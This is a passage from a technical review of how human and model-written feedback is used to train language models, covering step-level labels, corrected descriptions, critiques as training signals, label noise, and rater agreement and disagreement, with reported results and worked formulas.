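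With this judge, trained on step labels, the system solved 78% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on verdicts and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. But the verdicts covered a much larger, random set of solutions, while the step labels mostly covered wrong solutions that looked convincing.

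For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small judges on identical solutions, labelled by their large step-trained reward model instead of people. Step labels produced better judges than verdicts on whole solutions at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's verdicts also worked better than labels from an answer key, because a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still matches the key. So some of the advantage of step labels over an answer key comes from catching these solutions, and the rest from locating mistakes.

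Uesato and colleagues (2022) earlier found that step labels and verdicts led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, more feedback and harder problems, any of which could explain the difference in results.

Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to show people, favouring those that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the current reward model. The reward model must have scored at least one step in such a solution wrongly, so labelling it should be informative. They estimate that each labelled solution chosen this way is worth about 2.6 chosen at random. This figure also comes from the small experiment, in which a model did the labelling. People probably need longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one, and the figure doesn't account for that extra time. Retraining the selector during data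 collection was meant to keep its choices up to date, but it made training unstable and brought no gain.

Developers soon found ways to produce step labels without people. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several systems, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that estimate these labels by repeated sampling. Usually, a model finishes the solution many times from each step. If eight of ten attempts from step 3 reach the correct answer of 50 km, but none from step 4 do, step 4 is probably wrong. This method requires knowing the correct final answer.

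*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes two later developments. Some researchers train step-level judges with formal checking tools instead of human labels. Others apply step labels to agents, which carry out tasks over many actions. It is often unclear whether a single action was right, so the labels have to be estimated from how the task turned out. Human step labels are therefore most useful where neither an answer key nor a program can check the work.

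### Rewriting the faulty passage

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop a model called Muffin from describing things that weren't in a photograph. Ranking two descriptions is awkward when each has its own mistakes, and the preferred one may still contain an error, such as the wrong time on a clock. The researchers therefore asked people to correct the false passages instead. People corrected 1,400 descriptions, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages each.

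Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one into three parts:

difference = real quality + superficial habits + random variation in wording

Two separately written descriptions differ in accuracy, in superficial features such as word choice, and in random ways. A model that learns from rankings may pick up a superficial habit, such as overusing certain words, and it needs many examples to average out the random variation. A corrected description differs from the original only where the original was false, which removes most of the superficial and random differences.

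They trained the model with a version of DPO that gives the corrected words extra weight:

score = (sum of log-probabilities of unchanged words + γ × the same sum for corrected words) / N

Here γ is greater than 1, and N is the number of unchanged words plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If a description has 60 unchanged words and 4 corrected ones, the corrected words normally have 6% of the weight. With γ = 5, they have 20/80 = 25%.

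In human evaluations, the share of answers with an invented or wrongly described object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 34.8%. The share with any false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. LLaVA-RLHF, a rival model trained on 10,000 rankings, had rates of 37.7% and 72.6% on the same two measures.

This comparison suggests that 1,400 corrected descriptions can help more than 10,000 rankings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. The two projects started from different models. Yu and colleagues also trained theirs on human-written answers to questions about pictures, which substantially reduced false statements by itself, and they stopped cropping training images, because cropping can remove an object that the text mentions. Performance also got worse in some ways, with Muffin's score for detailed description falling from 79.7 to 75.3. The corrections would save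 human time only if each one took less than about seven times as long as a ranking.

### Turning a critique into a training signal

The easiest way to train on a critique is to turn it into a score, but this discards most of its content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two comments that might both become 0.8, one describing an answer as correct but redundant and the other describing an answer as compact but full of typos.

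Their alternative is to put the comment in front of the instruction and train the model to produce the answer that received it. When the model is in use, the developer puts praise there instead. In theory, the probability of each answer then becomes proportional to

old probability of the answer × chance that the answer would receive this praise

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time, and correct answers have a 90% chance of praise while wrong ones have a 10% chance. Then 9% of all answers are correct and praised (0.1 × 0.9), and another 9% are wrong and praised (0.9 × 0.1). Half of the praised answers are correct, so asking the model for a praiseworthy answer raises its success rate from 10% to 50%. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat training on scores.

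A model can often fix its answer after reading a critique, but users want a good answer the first time, when there is no critique to read. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts usually improves the second attempt and does little for the first. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to improve the first attempt.

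In the first method, self-distillation, the model attempts a problem, reads a critique and revises its answer. Training then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original problem alone, as if there had been no first attempt and no critique. The strength of the push is

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

If two of eight first attempts at the walking problem are right, and all eight are right after the critiques, Song and colleagues' formula gives each revised answer a push of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The more usual formula subtracts the average reward of the revised answers, which would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing when the critiques worked best. With Song and colleagues' formula, the push disappears only when all the first attempts are also right.

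The second method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict critiques of its attempts, alongside the usual training on rewards. This is useful when success is rare. A model that solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts learns almost nothing from rewards, but it can learn from a critique of every failure. To predict the critiques, it has to represent what makes an attempt wrong, and that representation may also help it solve the problem.

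The table shows performance on the first attempt, without a critique. The first five rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a score out of 10.

| Test | Before training | Rewards only, one attempt | Rewards, with a critique between two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
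| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles and small in mathematics. The puzzles' test problems closely resembled the training problems, so an explanation of one mistake probably applied to many others. On MATH500, the two methods beat training on rewards by 2 to 4 points, and on AIME24 the difference was about one question out of 30.

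Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did much worse, so the gain doesn't come just from having a second attempt. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. The larger model may have helped by explaining mistakes or by revealing how to solve the problem, and this test can't distinguish the two.

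*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GOLF. When a model fails several times at the same task, GOLF shows it all the failed attempts with a critique of each, and the model writes new answers. If hardly any of the original attempts succeeded, a successful new answer replaces one of the failures in the training data.

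Training on scores alone took 2.2 times as many steps to reach its final performance as GOLF took to match it. But the model also writes a second set of answers in each GOLF step, so the saving in computation is probably much smaller.

GOLF outperformed an earlier method that used only critiques. Of the two models tested, Qwen-3-8B averaged 67.0 across the benchmarks with scores alone, 67.0 with critiques and 69.3 with GOLF, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.9, 40.9 and 50.2. Critiques of single answers therefore added almost nothing here. The gain came from adding the other failed attempts and training the model to make better revisions, and it was much larger for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

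### How much comes from simply trying again?

A model may also do better on a second attempt because of luck or extra time to think. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much of the improvement these two factors explain. They used 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters and tested every model as a student with every model as its teacher. The student had up to ten attempts at a problem, and the teacher commented after each failure without giving the answer. In the control condition, the student was only asked to revise its previous solution.

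This experiment measured revision while the models were in use, so none of them learned anything permanent. The experiment is still relevant to training, since self-distillation can only teach a model the improvements that its revisions contain.

| Solved within ten attempts | Retrying alone | Comments from the same model | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
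| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On Omni-MATH, student models solved about 23% of the problems on the first attempt. Retrying without feedback added 21 percentage points, more than half of the 37-point gain from retrying with the best teacher's feedback. Without this control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from feedback.

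Retrying alone still gives the student some feedback. An automatic checker ends the episode once the answer is right, so each new request implies that the last answer was wrong. This makes retrying a useful control, because the difference between it and the best teacher is roughly what good critiques add to knowing only that an answer was wrong.

The figures for the best teacher are somewhat higher than a developer could expect, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, and a developer would have to choose in advance. Averaged over all 13 teachers, students solved 52.1% of the Omni-MATH problems. With the worst teacher for each student, the average was 15.8 points lower than with the best, or about 45%, which is hardly better than with no teacher.

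On Omni-MATH, comments from the same model raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 34.4% to 62.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 67.8% to 61.5%. A mistaken comment can lead a model away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

Gains depended much more on the student than on the teacher, with differences between students accounting for about 80–96% of the variation and differences between teachers for 1–13%. The ability to use feedback is partly separate from the ability to do the task. For example, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% of the programming problems on its first attempt and about 81% after feedback, while Gemma4-31B started lower, at about 58%, and reached 91%.

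These percentages exaggerate the importance of the learner's ability to use feedback, because the gains include what each student would have achieved by retrying alone and because the students ranged from very weak to fairly strong. For a single student, the choice of teacher can still make a large difference. In 30–41% of the comparisons between two teachers, the one that was worse at the task got better results from the student.

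### Explaining the mistake or showing the right action

People who find a mistake can often supply the right action with little extra effort, so a critique is useful only if it adds something to that correction. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested whether it does, using models that act as shopping assistants or handle requests about flights and orders. Each student model attempted the training tasks 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every action, as the expert does in DAgger, and wrote a correction and a short critique for each mistake. For example, the expert might note that the agent had changed a reservation without the required check.

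The researchers trained four students in two environments on different parts of this feedback. In three of the conditions, the student's mistake stayed in the training example, followed by a message saying that it was a mistake. These are the average success rates over the eight combinations:

| What the student learned from each mistake | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 42.8% |
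| The corrected action in place of the mistake | 51.2% |
| The mistake, then the corrected action | 52.5% |
| The mistake, then the critique | 57.4% |
| The mistake, then the critique and the corrected action | 59.5% |

Adding critiques raised performance by an average of 8.4 points, about as much as the corrected actions had. The critiques helped in all eight combinations, but one gained 27 points while the other seven gained an average of 5.6. The trained students received no critiques during the test, so they had learned to act better and not just to respond to advice.

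Students learned more from critiques alone than from corrected actions alone. This is surprising, but a critique often makes the right action obvious and also states the rule the student broke. That rule applies to every customer, while the corrected action may be to look up just one.

The expert could see the reference solution and the grading criteria for each task. When Zeng and colleagues took this information away, the success rate of the three smaller students on flights and orders fell by 7.5 points on average. Two of the three then did worse than students trained only on corrected actions from an expert that could see the solution. For those two, the expert's access to the solution mattered more than its explanations of mistakes. Detailed instructions on what to look for made much less difference.

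Critiques also helped when Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own attempts and could see the solution. Its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on flights and orders and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping. So critiques can be useful even when the teacher is no more capable than the student, as long as the teacher has better information.

Copying the expert's own complete attempts was unreliable. On the shopping tasks, it lowered the three smaller students' success rates to 15–19%, below where they had started, because they kept searching and never bought anything. On flights and orders, copying did slightly better than critiques for two of the three students, and combining both methods did better still.

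Student models also need feedback on what they did right. When Zeng and colleagues removed one student model's correct actions from its training data, its success rate fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. A weight of 0.1 on those actions worked better than 0.01 or 0.5.

### Making 12,000 human critiques go further

Human critiques are scarce, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to extend a small number of them to a larger collection of preference labels. They trained generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so rewarding only the choice can reinforce a critique that makes no sense.

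Their data had 12,000 pairs of answers with human critiques and 48,000 with only preference labels. A large language model turned each human critique into a list of key points. Li and colleagues then trained a second model to write such lists for new pairs, and a third to check whether the reward model's critique covered each point. The critique gets the score

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points it gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. With three right, one missing and one wrong, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Leaving out the wrong point would raise the score to 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so the formula favours silence over a false statement. The reward model earns this bonus only if it also chooses the right answer.

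If every attempt at a pair leads to the wrong choice, the reward model gets the list of missing and mistaken points and tries once more. It isn't told which answer people preferred, so it can't succeed just by switching its choice.

The table shows the average accuracy on seven tests of reward models:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
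| Reinforcement learning on all 60,000 preference labels | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| The same, with rewards for resembling human critiques (RM-NLHF) | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| The same, with key points (EnGRICH) | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The benefit of human critiques depended on how they were used. Training the smaller model to imitate them made it worse, and turning them into a single similarity score added almost nothing beyond the preference labels. Using the key points added about 3 percentage points.

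Most of that gain depended on extending the critiques to other data. When Li and colleagues used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs that people had critiqued, Gemma3-12B averaged 67.4%, the same as with preference labels alone. Accuracy and the quality of the reward model's critiques rose as the number of human critiques grew from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

The better reward model also produced a better policy. On a test of following precise instructions, a policy that started at 84.8% fell to 83.7% when trained with a reward model based only on preference labels, and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH. But a strong language model helped interpret the human critiques, and perhaps it could have written equally useful ones itself. Testing that would require a second run with 12,000 machine-written critiques.

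### Would human explanations work as well?

People supplied the step labels in PRM800K, the corrections in RLHF-V and the original critiques in EnGRICH. Models generated the feedback in the experiments by Song, Huang, Cupiał and Zeng and their respective colleagues, and in Lightman and colleagues' controlled comparison. So there is fairly direct evidence that people can usefully mark or correct mistakes, but most of the evidence that written explanations help further comes from feedback generated by models.

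Feedback from human experts should help in the same basic way as feedback from machine teachers. Marking a mistake keeps the good steps from being penalized, and stating a rule helps the model with later problems. The size of the gains is less likely to carry over, partly because the machine teachers reviewed so much. Zeng and colleagues' shopping experiment had 100 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each and up to 30 actions per attempt, for a total of up to 48,000 actions. At 30 seconds per action, a person would need up to 400 hours to review them.

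People also write less usable comments. Luo, Liu and colleagues mention remarks such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", which give the model little more than a verdict on its answer. The machine teachers were instructed to identify one specific mistake, and some could see the solution. Human reviewers may benefit from the same help. On the language puzzles, giving the teacher the answer raised the share that Gemma 4 students solved from 19.5% to 46.3%. An expert who reviews an agent's work should therefore probably have the answer key, the customer's records and the company's rules.

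Before paying for explanations, developers also need to test whether their model can use them. They could give it a few hundred problems and compare its revisions after a critique with its revisions after being told only that its answer was wrong. If the two sets of revisions are equally good, the critiques add nothing to self-distillation, although training the model to predict them might still help.

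Even if critiques help, one is worth writing only if it teaches the model more than the verdicts an expert could give in the same time. When finding the mistake takes most of that time anyway, as it often does in a long proof or a computer program, writing down the reason takes little extra time, so the critique is much easier to justify.

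## What makes feedback good enough to learn from?

An explanation can be detailed and well aimed but still wrong, and training will push the model towards it anyway. Feedback also needs several other properties besides correctness:

| Property | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The feedback matches the truth, where there is one | Error rate against an answer key or a careful second check |
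| Consistency | The same person would repeat it, and other people would agree | Repeated questions, and agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa |
| Specificity | It shows what is wrong, or how much better one answer is | The number of levels or separate questions |
| Relevance | It concerns outputs the current model would still produce | The share of judged outputs that come from the current model |
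| Coverage | It catches most of the model's errors | The share of known errors that people flag |
| Independence | The judge would say the same without seeing the model's own verdict | A comparison of blind and unblinded answers |

Correctness has by far the best evidence linking it to the trained model's performance. Most of the evidence on relevance, coverage and independence is about the feedback itself, not what a model learned from it.

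### What a wrong label costs

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad. A person labels each one but makes a random mistake in a fraction e of cases. The information in each label is

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

At an error rate of 20%, H(e) is 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722, so a label contains about 0.28 bits. At 5%, H(e) is 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286, so a label contains about 0.71 bits. The more accurate label contains about 2.6 times as much information, which would justify paying up to 2.6 times as much for it. A label that is wrong half the time contains no information, but one that is always wrong contains a full bit, because a developer who knew this could reverse every answer.

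When several people label the same answer, a majority vote can correct random mistakes. If each person errs independently 20% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and the majority of five 5.8%. For training, though, it is often better to collect labels on different answers. Five votes on one answer yield about 0.7 bits of information, while single votes on five different answers yield up to 1.4 bits, and training can average out random errors across similar answers. Repeated votes make more sense for a test set, where mistakes directly distort the score.

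Voting doesn't correct mistakes that annotators share. Suppose half of the 20% error rate comes from answers that every annotator misjudges, such as a confident explanation with a false premise. Five votes reduce the error rate only to about 11%, and more votes can't reduce it below 10%. Because the annotators agree on these answers, agreement statistics look good and the model learns the mistakes as truth. Finding these mistakes requires an outside check, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code or a judge with different knowledge.

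Even a low error rate can make most flags wrong when violations are rare. Say 100 of 10,000 adverts break the rules, and a person misjudges 5% of the violations and 5% of the harmless adverts. They will correctly flag 95 adverts and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of their flags will be right.

### Models trained on wrong answers

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) directly measured how much wrong reference answers harm training. Zhu and Kang trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with rewards from a program that compares each attempt with a reference answer. They also checked 20 of the supposedly wrong reference answers from an earlier study by Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were right. In that study, a model trained only on "wrong" answers came within 5% of a model trained on right ones, which had suggested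 that references hardly need to be correct. Some of the problems had more than one valid answer, and sometimes the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed about 16% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong.

On this cleaned set, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. It fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were, which left the model no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

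Ordinary human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a standard dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected the mistakes they found in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is unusually clean evidence that better labels make a better model, because the questions and the number of examples stayed the same.

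Reward models seem to tolerate more noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used preference labels with seven levels, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones made no real difference, and the reward models still learned something useful when half were random. However, the two studies define noise differently. A random choice among seven levels reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the preferences.

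The type of error matters too. A wrong reference answer is wrong every time the model attempts the problem, so the errors don't average out. Lv and colleagues, whose work Zhu and Kang criticise, instead flipped up to 40% of individual rewards at random, and their model still improved a lot.

Some systematic errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifted labels by one level and found that the reward model's average test score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, even when every label was shifted, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. The method learns where the boundaries between levels lie, so it can adjust for raters who are uniformly too generous. It probably couldn't adjust for raters who overrate long answers, because that error looks just like a real preference.

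If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, an algorithm can partly correct for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a version of DPO for labels that have been flipped with probability ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the given label has a weight of 1.33 and its reverse has a weight of −0.33. With ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and there is nothing to learn from the labels.

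Robust methods can perform worse than standard ones when labels are clean. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), standard DPO beat two robust versions without noise, but one of them overtook it as noise increased. Zhu and Kang tried five modified algorithms for learning from wrong reference answers. With half of the references wrong, none recovered the lost performance, even one given the true error rate. Such corrections assume that errors occur at random, but real errors depend on the question.

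The textbook estimates that 5–20% of labels in most real preference data are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of 321,600 human preference labels. If those errors were random, the set would contain about as much information as 16,000 labels with a 5% error rate. But there are no correct answers to check preferences against, so the 39% probably includes a lot of genuine disagreement.

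### What 94% agreement can hide

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters look at 100 adverts. Each flags 5, and they agree on 2 of those. Each has also flagged 3 that the other passed, so they disagree on 6 adverts and agree on 94. If they had flagged adverts at random at the same rates, they would both have flagged 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and both passed 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, for a chance agreement of 90.5%. So

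κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

An agreement of 94% sounds excellent, but when one rater flagged an advert, the other did so only 40% of the time.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If each rater had flagged 50 adverts and they still disagreed on 6, kappa would be 0.88. Google's ad-safety study applied its threshold of 0.8 to sets in which about 40% of the adverts broke the rules. The same experts might well fall short of that threshold on ordinary traffic.

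Two related statistics are common in studies with more raters or longer scales. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. It can be low because the raters are unreliable or because the items are nearly alike.

People tend to agree least on the cases that active learning favours. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers applied the same written rules to ten texts on which language models agreed and ten on which the models disagreed, the kind that query by committee would pick. Two crowdworkers' answers were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the second group.

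### Mistakes, values and missing opinions

Disagreement has several causes, and they call for different remedies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether people's answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. This table adapts their categories and adds plain mistakes:

| Cause of disagreement | What happens if people answer again | What a developer can do |
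|---|---|---|
| A mistake | They change their answer once they notice the error | Check the label or outvote it |
| Different readings of the question | They repeat their answers, but agree once the question is clearer | Rewrite the question |
| No settled opinion | Their answers change with the day or the wording | Give the answers less weight |
| Different values | They repeat their answers even when the question is clear | Keep the range of views, or decide openly whose view counts |

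Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable human judgments in two datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies out of 100, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

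The researchers judged that people had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. All the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, came from missing opinions, while those on value-laden questions mostly came from opinions formed on the spot. How a model scores a greeting matters little, so this somewhat weakens the claim that missing opinions are a problem for the judgments that matter most.

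The second dataset, PluriHarms, is more concerning. Its annotators rate how harmful a request is on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version of it.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness rather than just adding noise.

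Another possible explanation is that filtering on consistency selects strict raters as well as thoughtful ones, because a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

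The opposing view is that disagreement is information that developers should keep. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) tries to match the range of human answers instead of a single truth. If 60% of people would answer one way and 40% the other, the model should answer in the same proportions. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the handling of disagreement affects training. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses, with about three people rating each one. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, which they combined in five ways. A language model scored the models' outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1.

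| How the ratings were combined | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting, but it also gives the model about three times as many training labels. Requiring unanimity, by contrast, discards most of the data. Averaging and majority voting are more comparable because both give one label per response, and averaging still did 45% better.

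This may have little to do with preserving minority views. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. Averaging also removes the disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is a good argument against throwing ratings away, but weak evidence that the models learned from the disagreement itself.

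Another of their experiments provides better evidence that some disagreement between raters is real. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on the same scale, than text from models trained on the same number of men's ratings. The difference is small, but random answers wouldn't produce a difference in a consistent direction.

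These two positions are compatible if developers first test how stable each person's answers are. If someone gives the same unpopular answer to a reworded question a week later, they have a view that a majority vote would erase. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 has no stable view, and a model trained to match the full range of answers would copy that instability as if it were diversity. Developers needn't repeat every question, since Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can give some idea of how stable the answers are.

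### Asking a narrower question

Some disagreement disappears when the question is more specific. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a first pilot with one general question, annotators hardly agreed beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the next pilot and 0.43 in the main study. Annotators agreed more on the topic than on the portrayal, so splitting the question also showed where the difficulty lay.

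The narrower questions also improved the trained model when the language model GPT-5.2 did the labelling. Classifiers trained on its 24,774 labels clearly beat those trained on 3,800 human labels, but only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the people. Its labels cost $28, and the human ones cost $316. The human training labels were at a disadvantage in both number and quality, because each came from a single crowdworker, while the test labels were majority votes.

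Feedback can also show how much better one answer is than another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a reward model trained on the strength of each preference made 282 errors on a standard test, 35% fewer than the 433 made by a model trained only on the direction. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 after the researchers converted the same ratings to "agree" or "disagree". Part of this difference may be due to the amount of data, because the conversion dropped all the neutral ratings.

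Strength labels, which record which of two preferences is stronger, have to be accurate to be useful. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collected these labels from annotators, then randomly flipped some of them. When half were flipped, the labels carried no information, and win rates fell for both versions of the method. One version's accuracy on familiar data rose slightly, however, possibly because the noise reduced overfitting, so measuring that accuracy alone would have missed the damage.

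### Whether feedback reaches the current model's errors

Labels can be correct and consistent but irrelevant because they concern mistakes the model no longer makes. The best evidence that relevance matters for training is the gap between offline and online methods in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, although those methods also differed in other ways.

A change of model can also affect how reliable the judges are. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate mental health advice from four language models. The psychiatrists' ratings of how clear a response was about the limits of AI differed more for GPT-5 than for Llama 3.2, with average deviations of 0.92 and 0.65 points on a five-point scale. A team that switches models should therefore measure agreement between its judges again on the new model's answers.

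Coverage is hard to measure because somebody has to know which errors people missed. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used two clinically trained raters as the reference. They looked at replies to people who were venting or seeking advice online, and identified where the model endorsed the writer's account, for example by agreeing that somebody else was to blame. About three ordinary raters per reply looked for the same behaviour, and their majority vote caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had identified. The vote was better at detecting soothing replies, catching 86% of those instances.

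If a developer trained a model on those majority votes, the 12 missed instances would count as acceptable behaviour. Ordinary preference ratings would not discourage that behaviour any better. Replies written as a friend endorsed the writer's account more often than replies written as a therapist, but people rated the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Chi and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgments, so the effect on a trained model is a reasonable guess.

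Covering a wider variety of cases doesn't necessarily help either. Hakimi and colleagues tried four rules for choosing comments to label, including two diversity rules, and none reliably beat random selection. They had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration, so even a random sample contained many useful cases.

### When the judge sees the model's answer first

Correcting a model's labels is quicker than labeling from scratch, but it makes agreement hard to interpret. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed the emotions that a language model had assigned to 40 short texts and agreed with the model 70–80% of the time. The researchers then tried having them label texts without seeing the model's answers, but went back to having them review the model's labels for the remaining 160. People who review existing labels may accept some they wouldn't have chosen,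 so the 70–80% could reflect real agreement, deference or both. A fair test would hide the model's label on randomly chosen items and compare agreement rates with and without it.

In a more extreme form of dependence, Zhu and Kang trained a model using its own wrong answers as the reference answers. The model already tended to give those answers, so it earned 149% more reward than with correct ones and explored fewer alternatives, which they call a confirmation bias loop. But using random numbers as reference answers did even more damage, leaving the model less accurate than before training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can't learn much from its own errors, but it doesn't show that they are worse than other errors.

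Using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem. In Chi and colleagues' study, two language models from different companies agreed with each other on endorsement at a kappa of 0.75, but with the experts' average at only 0.63 and 0.65. The models may share tendencies in judging that the experts don't. If so, adding more AI judges would make the labels more consistent without making them more correct.

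### Experts and ordinary annotators on the same items

Studies comparing experts with ordinary annotators often have them label different cases. Hakimi and colleagues avoided this by having an expert relabel 120 comments that crowdworkers had already labeled, without seeing their answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority vote on 88.3% of the comments (kappa = 0.73). Agreement was 96.3% where the crowdworkers had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split.

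These percentages correspond to 3 disagreements among 81 unanimous comments and 11 among 39 split ones. Sending only the split comments to the expert would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements in about a third of the expert's time. With only one expert, it isn't certain that the expert was right each time. Still, the expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other (average kappas of 0.65 and 0.47).

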